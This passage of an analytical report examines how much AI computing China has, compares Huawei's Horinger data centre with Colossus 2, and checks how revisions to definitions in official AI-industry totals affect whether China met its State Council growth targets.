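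The gap is easier to see by comparing individual companies. Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, an average of about 18 billion dollars a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast in October 2025 that it would spend 91 to 93 billion dollars that year, about five times as much. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 spending at more than 150 billion dollars, which looks like a mistake or a figure for a later period. ByteDance, another of China's biggest buyers of AI chips, doesn't publish comparable accounts.

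Capital spending includes buildings and equipment for other purposes, so none of these amounts is purely for AI.

### How much of the world's AI computing China has

Three estimates put China's AI computing at the equivalent of about 1 million, 1.6 million and 2.8 million Nvidia H100s. They differ mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest figure is for chips that Chinese companies own. At the end of 2025 these companies held just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Each of the top American cloud companies held more, and China's share had fallen over time. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and a later Epoch AI figure is 20 million.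 Five percent of those totals is 0.75 million to 1 million H100-equivalents.

MIIT's figure of 1,590 EFLOPS, equal to about 1.6 million H100s, covers equipment in China. The highest estimate is from *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its central estimate is equal to 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and covers all the computing that Chinese users can access, including smuggled chips and computing rented over the internet.

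Whether a particular machine counts depends on who owns it and where it is:

| | MIIT | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips in a Chinese company's data centre in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia chips that a Chinese company owns in Malaysia | No | Yes | Probably |
| Nvidia chips that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud company in Malaysia | No | No, they count as American | Yes |
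| Smuggled Nvidia chips in China | Only if the operator reports them | No | Yes |

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips rented abroad without adding anything to MIIT's figure, but it can lose access if the cloud company's government changes the rules. The national figure is therefore not enough to tell whether Chinese developers are short of computing or how much the best of them can use.

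MIIT's figure is 1.6 to 2.1 times Epoch AI's estimate, partly because the two count different chips. The China category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and excludes smuggled chips. MIIT's total should include chips from Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and other Chinese suppliers, as well as older chips that are still running, while Epoch AI's ownership data begin in 2022. These differences could explain most of the gap, but the published data are not detailed enough to confirm it.

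Huawei's sales allow a partial check of the official computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) includes an Epoch AI estimate that the company had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so together they equal about 690,000 H100s, or 36 percent of the 1,882 EFLOPS that MIIT reported for that month. The true share must have been lower, because chips take about four months to go from sale to use. Older Huawei chips, foreign chips and chips from other domestic suppliers would have to provide well over half of the official capacity. That is possible, but it makes the official figure look high rather than low.

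China is far behind the US on all three estimates. MIIT's 1.6 million is about 8 percent of the 20 million world total, and ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is 14 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These figures are consistent with China's official claim to rank second in the world, since no other country is close to the American share.

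### One site in Inner Mongolia and one in Tennessee

National totals do not show whether a country can concentrate its computing in one place, which matters for training the largest models. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye found that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

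The researchers began with satellite photographs. The type, size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much heat it can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Four buildings at Horinger had dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 megawatts. The researchers judged that three of the four were running, based on signs such as moving fans and what looked like water vapour. They then estimated which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

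The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger could have 3 to 12 percent of its capacity, so it is much smaller across that whole range.

Horinger is in the Hohhot area, so the estimate is also a rare outside check on an official regional figure. The estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents are about 80 EFLOPS. Hohhot reported about 120 EFLOPS of AI computing in June 2026, before the third Huawei building had opened. The two figures are compatible, though Huawei's site would have to be a large part of the city's total.

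Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's capacity, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is about half of the 2,185 EFLOPS that MIIT reported for all of China in June 2026. CAICT's January report supports an estimate of this size. It put the American site's first phase at 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which would equal nearly 1.4 million H100s at Cottier and Bye's rate of 2.5 H100s per chip of that generation.

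Huawei would need about 1.5 million 910C chips to match Colossus 2, far more than it had sold to all its customers by March 2026. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one in Ulanqab and one in Wuhu.

### A broad industry that trails at the frontier

The case that China is a strong AI power rests mainly on how widely it makes and uses AI. Applications account for 55 percent of CAICT's total. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and 88 percent of organisations surveyed in Greater China used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, compared with 90 percent in North America, according to Stanford HAI. The survey results are self-reported and give little information about how much each organisation uses AI.

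Usage data are stronger evidence because they measure activity. According to CAICT's January report, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, processed 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, compared with 42 trillion at Google. Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are also popular abroad. CAICT says the share of adapted models built on Chinese ones rose from 10 percent in February 2024 to 60 percent in August 2025.

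Chinese models are also closer in performance to American ones than the investment figures would suggest. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. It also puts China ahead in the number of AI publications, citations and patents, though the US still produced more of the top models and more influential patents.

A small lead in an overall score can hide a larger one on difficult tasks. In CAICT's tests, Chinese language models were about level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning, which CAICT considered one of the main causes of the overall gap. This admission is fairly persuasive because it comes from the ministry's own institute. Computing power is a plausible reason for the gap, since developers need a great deal of it to train and run reasoning models, but the tests do not establish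 the cause.

The investment figures show the same division within the industry. In 2025, American companies attracted 110 times as much private money as Chinese ones in generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, and 11 times as much in the rest of AI.

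## Measuring growth against the government's targets

By CAICT's current measure, China's core AI industry passed the government's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan in 2025. But the published series has shifted upward at least twice since the government set that target in 2017. Starting from the level published for 2023, the 2025 total would be almost exactly 1 trillion yuan, and starting from the ministry's level for 2019, it would probably fall well short. The newer targets mostly concern how widely people and companies use AI, which the 1.2 trillion yuan figure does not measure.

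### The 2017 targets

The State Council set the targets in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017).

| Year | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Core growth needed per year since the previous target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | – |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | 22% |
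| 2030 | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 20% |

In the Chinese text, available on the website of CICPA, the national accountants' institute, the 2020 target was for the core industry to exceed 150 billion yuan and "drive" (带动) related industries worth over 1 trillion. The English wording confusingly reverses this relationship, with the core industry "exceeding 1 trillion RMB as driven by the scale of related industries".

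CAICT's growth rates imply a total of about 1.275 trillion yuan for 2025, more than three times the core target for that year. According to Xinhua's reports, neither Minister Li in March 2026 nor Wei Wei in December gave a total for related industries, so half of the plan's size targets have no published figure to compare them with.

### Published totals from 2017 to 2023

The plan gave no figure for the industry's size in 2017. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan, which made the 2020 target a tenfold increase in three years.

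In September 2020 Vice Minister Wang Zhijun put the core industry at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019 (Xinhua, *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019*, 2020). JILPT (2023), a Japanese labour research institute, charted a series for 2017 to 2021, citing a Chinese report on internet development, and its total for 2019 is five times Wang's. *China makes progress in AI industry* (People's Daily Online, 2023) gave 508 billion yuan for 2022, and *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) gave 578.4 billion for 2023.

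| Year | Total (billion yuan) | Growth | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21.7 | – | Internet report |
| 2018 | 33.9 | 56% | Internet report |
| 2019 | 51 | 50% on 33.9 | MIIT |
| 2019 | 263.5 | 677% on 33.9 | Internet report |
| 2020 | 303.1 | 15% | Internet report |
| 2021 | 404.1 | 33% | Internet report |
| 2022 | 508 | 18%, as published | CAICT |
| 2023 | 578.4 | 13.9%, as published | Report of June 2024 |
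| 2023 | About 732 | – | Calculated from CAICT's 2024 total |

The internet report's series almost certainly changes definition between 2018 and 2019. An industry that grew 56 percent one year is unlikely to have grown nearly eightfold the next, and the ministry's figure of 51 billion yuan fits the earlier trend. The series is labelled "AI industry" without "core", so its later figures may cover more kinds of business.

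Officials then compared totals from before and after this break. Xinhua Silk Road, the news agency's business information service, reported in 2022 that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, "six times more" than in 2019, while the number of core companies had risen only 15 percent. If both figures were right, average revenue per company would have risen from about 20 million yuan to 133 million in three years. According to Global Times, MIIT said the industry grew 700 percent from 2019 to 2022. Growth of that size would take 51 billion yuan to 408 billion, so the ministry probably divided a total under the wider definition by one under the narrower. In the internet report's own series, the industry grew 53 percent from 2019 to 2021.

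The other break is in 2023, between the 578.4 billion yuan published at the time and the 732 billion implied by CAICT's later growth rate. Shao Yongyu's *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (2026), a set of slides on a Japanese government science agency's website, charts CAICT's totals and describes 2023 as the year of fastest growth. The rate published for that year was 13.9 percent, the slowest of any year since 2021. The chart very likely joins the old 2022 total of 508 billion yuan to the revised 2023 total of 732 billion, which makes growth appear to be 44 percent.

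CCID's estimates of the industry's size have also risen. In early 2023, Global Times reported CCID's forecast that the core industry would grow 24.8 percent a year and pass 600 billion yuan in 2026. That rate implies about 247 billion for 2022, less than half of CAICT's figure. CCID's later total of over 700 billion for 2024 came with a claim that growth had exceeded 20 percent for several years, but CAICT's published rate for 2022 and the rate published for 2023 were both below 20 percent.

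Reporters also disagreed on what the totals measured. Xinhua called the 508 billion yuan "added value". *China to accelerate AI industry policies* (Ma, 2023) called a rounded figure of 500 billion "market size" when reporting a speech by Vice Minister Xu Xiaolan. Both figures most likely refer to revenue, as do the later totals.

### What a break does to the growth rate

Dividing the 2025 total by the ministry's total for 2019 gives spectacular growth:

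1,275 ÷ 51 = 25

25^(1/6) ≈ 1.71, or 71 percent a year for six years

A safer method is to link the series, using only growth rates whose two years come from the same source:

| Period | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | 404.1 ÷ 263.5 ≈ 1.534 |
| 2022 | 1.18 |
| 2023 | 1.139 |
| 2024 | 1.24 |
| 2025 | 1.40 |

Multiplying these together gives about 3.58, or growth of 24 percent a year. The industry therefore grew to about three and a half times its 2019 size. The rest of the apparent 25-fold increase comes from changes in what the totals include. Starting from 263.5 billion yuan and ignoring the 2023 break would give 30 percent a year.

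Linking assumes that the businesses in the narrow 2019 total grew at the same rate as those in the wider one. But a narrow total probably contains more young companies, which tend to grow faster.

### Whether China met its 2030 target early

The same growth rates give an estimate of what the 2025 total would have been if the definition had stayed fixed.

| Starting level | 2025 total (billion yuan) | 2025 target of 400 billion | 2030 target of 1 trillion |
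|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's current level | 1,275 | Met | Met |
| Level published for 2023 | 1,004 | Met | Too close to call |
| MIIT's level for 2019, with linked growth | 183 | Missed | Missed |
| MIIT's level for 2019, growing 50% a year | 581 | Met | Missed |

Starting from the 2023 level, whether the industry reached 1 trillion yuan by 2025 depends on rounding. CAICT's growth rates of 24 and 40 percent could be as low as 23.5 and 39.5 percent, which would put the total at about 996 billion yuan. Starting from the ministry's 2019 level, the industry would have needed to grow 64 percent a year to reach 1 trillion yuan by 2025.

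It is equally uncertain whether the industry met the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan. The internet report's figure of 303.1 billion yuan is about twice the target, but the ministry's figure of 51 billion for 2019 would have had to almost triple in one year to reach it.

It would help to know which level the State Council had in mind, but the passages of the plan that set the targets don't define "core industry". A later passage lists "new AI industries" to develop:

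- software and hardware for AI, including graphics chips
- robots
- self-driving vehicles, drones and unmanned ships
- virtual and augmented reality
- smart phones, watches, earpieces, glasses and in-car devices
- sensors and chips for connected objects

This list overlaps a good deal with what CAICT counts today, and suggests that the plan did not treat AI as software alone. But the plan never calls the list the "core industry", and it has no rule for how much of a phone or a car to count. The list also leaves out renting computing power and selling access to large models. The plan calls for AI supercomputing centres, but as supporting platforms for research.

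CAICT's foundation layer, which includes computing services as well as chips and servers, was worth about 493 billion yuan in 2025. If 275 billion yuan of the industry total, equal to 56 percent of that layer, fell outside what the State Council meant to count in 2017, the industry would still be short of the 2030 target. Nobody can tell from the plan's wording whether that much should be excluded.

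Since 2023 the industry has clearly grown faster than the 20 to 22 percent a year the plan required, by 24 percent and then 40 percent. This finding is better supported than the claim about the 2030 target, because both growth rates come from CAICT's current series.

### The newer targets

The main numerical targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 are for rates of use. "New-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The only goal for the industry's size is that the "core industries of the smart economy" grow rapidly by 2027. CCID uses that phrase for its 4.77 trillion yuan total, so even this goal may not refer to CAICT's measure.

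The guidelines don't specify what the 70 percent is a share of. China has more than 1.1 billion internet users, and more than 250 million people, or about 23 percent of that number, were using generative AI by April 2025, according to Global Times. The target could also be measured in devices. Wei said in December 2026 that shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, had exceeded 100 million in the first half of the year, Xinhua reported. At 200 million a year, it would take almost four years to ship one device for each of 770 million people, which is 70 percent of internet users. If the target is a share of new devices sold, the rate could pass 70 percent much sooner.

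The "AI + manufacturing" measures, which eight government bodies published in January 2026, have more specific goals for 2027, as CSET's translation shows:

| Goal for 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing | Use |
| 500 typical applications widely adopted | Use |
| 1,000 benchmark companies | Companies that officials select |
| 1,000 high-level industrial AI agents | Products |
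| 100 high-quality industrial datasets | Products |
| 2 or 3 globally influential companies that lead an "ecosystem" | Companies |
| Industry scale "among the highest in the world" | Size, with no amount in yuan |

The policy separates the "industrialization of intelligence", meaning the supply of AI, from the "intelligentization of industries", meaning its use by everyone else. CAICT's total covers only supply, so it excludes the gains to users that the policy is meant to produce.

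Several of the goals also depend on official selection. The government will have its 1,000 benchmark companies once it has chosen them, regardless of how much AI the rest of manufacturing uses. The targets for computing capacity, such as 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, measure equipment rather than its use.

### Do 30 percent of larger manufacturers use AI?

The official measure of AI use in manufacturing is the adoption rate among manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan. Li said in March 2026 that the rate was more than 30 percent by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua.

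The threshold of about 2.8 million dollars is the usual one in Chinese industrial statistics, and it includes many medium-sized and fairly small factories. Roughly half a million industrial companies meet it, most of them manufacturers, so 30 percent would be well over 100,000. The figure excludes smaller workshops, which are far more numerous and probably use less AI.

In their remarks as reported by Xinhua, neither Li nor Wei explained who collected the data, whether it came from a sample or from every company, or what a company had to do to count as a user. A factory where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot and a factory that runs its production line with AI might each count once. CAICT's January report gives examples of more extensive use, including an appliance maker that uses an AI platform to set up 85 injection-moulding machines when they switch products and has raised their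 overall effectiveness by 30 percent. The same report describes AI deployment in industry as generally still difficult and "shallow" (落地浅).

The share of manufacturers that use AI can also differ greatly from the share of goods they make. Suppose that the largest 10 percent of manufacturers make 70 percent of all goods and all use AI, while 22 percent of the others do. About 30 percent of manufacturers would then use AI, but they would make about 77 percent of the goods. If manufacturers of every size were equally likely to use AI, the users would make only about 30 percent.

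The rate gives no evidence of progress during 2026. In December, Wei said that use among major manufacturers had exceeded 30 percent "since" the launch of the AI manufacturing initiative in late 2025, but Li had already given the same threshold for the end of 2025. The government bodies drew up the measures on 25 December and posted them on 7 January, so the initiative is very unlikely to have produced a rate reached by 31 December. The true rate may well have risen since then, but "over 30 percent" could mean either 31 or 45 percent.

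Other published rates measure different things. Caixin reported in January that AI had reached more than 70 percent of "scenarios" in pilot factories, which are presumably among the most advanced in the country. CAICT found that production accounted for 25.9 percent of the industrial uses of large models it tracked, up from 18.8 percent. Yan reported that 15 percent of Chinese companies had adopted generative AI in 2023, and the survey that Stanford HAI published found that 88 percent of organisations in Greater China used AI of any kind in 2025.

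| Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|
| Over 30% | Manufacturers above the turnover threshold |
| Over 70% | Scenarios in pilot factories |
| 25.9% | Industrial uses of large models, not companies |
| 15% | Companies, generative AI only |
| 88% | Organisations that answered a survey |

Drawing on a Chinese university's study, Shao judged that AI use in manufacturing and energy was "not necessarily high" compared with other fields, though he added that Vice Minister Zhang's January remarks suggested rapid change. The 30 percent figure is believable as the share of companies with at least some AI, but it is weak evidence of how much their production depends on it.

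### The national AI fund

The 60-billion-yuan fund that Zhang mentioned in January is a policy tool, and its size does not show what it has achieved. It was registered in January 2025 with capital of 60.06 billion yuan (about 8.4 billion dollars), and the third phase of the state's chip investment fund is a partner. Wei said in December 2026 that the ministry would use the fund to draw in more private money. He did not say how much had been invested so far or name any company, according to Xinhua.

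The fund is large compared with recent AI investment in China, which CAICT put at 3.67 billion dollars, or about 26 billion yuan, for the first half of 2025. Smart robots received about 2.5 billion yuan, AI for medicine 1.6 billion and smart devices 1.3 billion. Investing a tenth of the fund in any one of these fields over a year would exceed the field's recent rate of investment. But the 60 billion yuan is to be invested over several years, so comparing all of it with a single year's investment overstates its relative size.

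The fund's investments can add to the 1.2 trillion yuan only indirectly. If the fund buys shares in a chip designer for 1 billion yuan, the industry's revenue stays the same. If the designer then spends 300 million yuan of that on Chinese AI servers, the server maker's revenue rises by 300 million. Public investment can therefore raise the total before the designer has sold any chips. This is another reason to look at use and profit as well as revenue.

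### Why a target needs a stable definition

When officials judge a policy by a total, a change in the total's definition can look like success. CAICT's higher level added about 154 billion yuan to the 2023 figure, more than the State Council's entire target for 2020. CAICT may have had good reasons for the change, since the industry now includes large models and AI phones and needs a different boundary than it did in 2019. Keeping an outdated definition for continuity would make the total less useful each year.

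When a definition changes, statisticians usually calculate at least one year under both the old and new versions. If CAICT had published 578.4 billion and 732 billion yuan for 2023 side by side, with a list of the businesses it had added, readers could have separated growth from reclassification. They could also have seen whether the 2025 total passed the 2030 target under the older definition.

The measure of the wider digital economy is better documented. The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 set a target of 10 percent of GDP for core digital industries, and the National Bureau of Statistics put their share at 10.5 percent for 2024. The bureau also publishes each group's share of the industries' value added under its 2021 classification, from 44.0 percent for applying digital technology to 3.1 percent for distributing and servicing digital products. Outsiders can therefore check which businesses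 are counted and which group the growth came from.

CAICT's draft standards on the boundary of the AI industry and on identifying AI companies could do the same for AI. Its January report lists them under the plan numbers 2025-0255T-YD and 2025-0256T-YD. Adopting them will probably raise or lower the total again. For example, if the new boundary reduced the 2025 total from 1.275 trillion yuan to 1.1 trillion, and the 2026 total was 1.43 trillion, the industry would have grown by 30 percent. Comparing the 2026 total with the original 2025 figure would show growth of only 12 percent.
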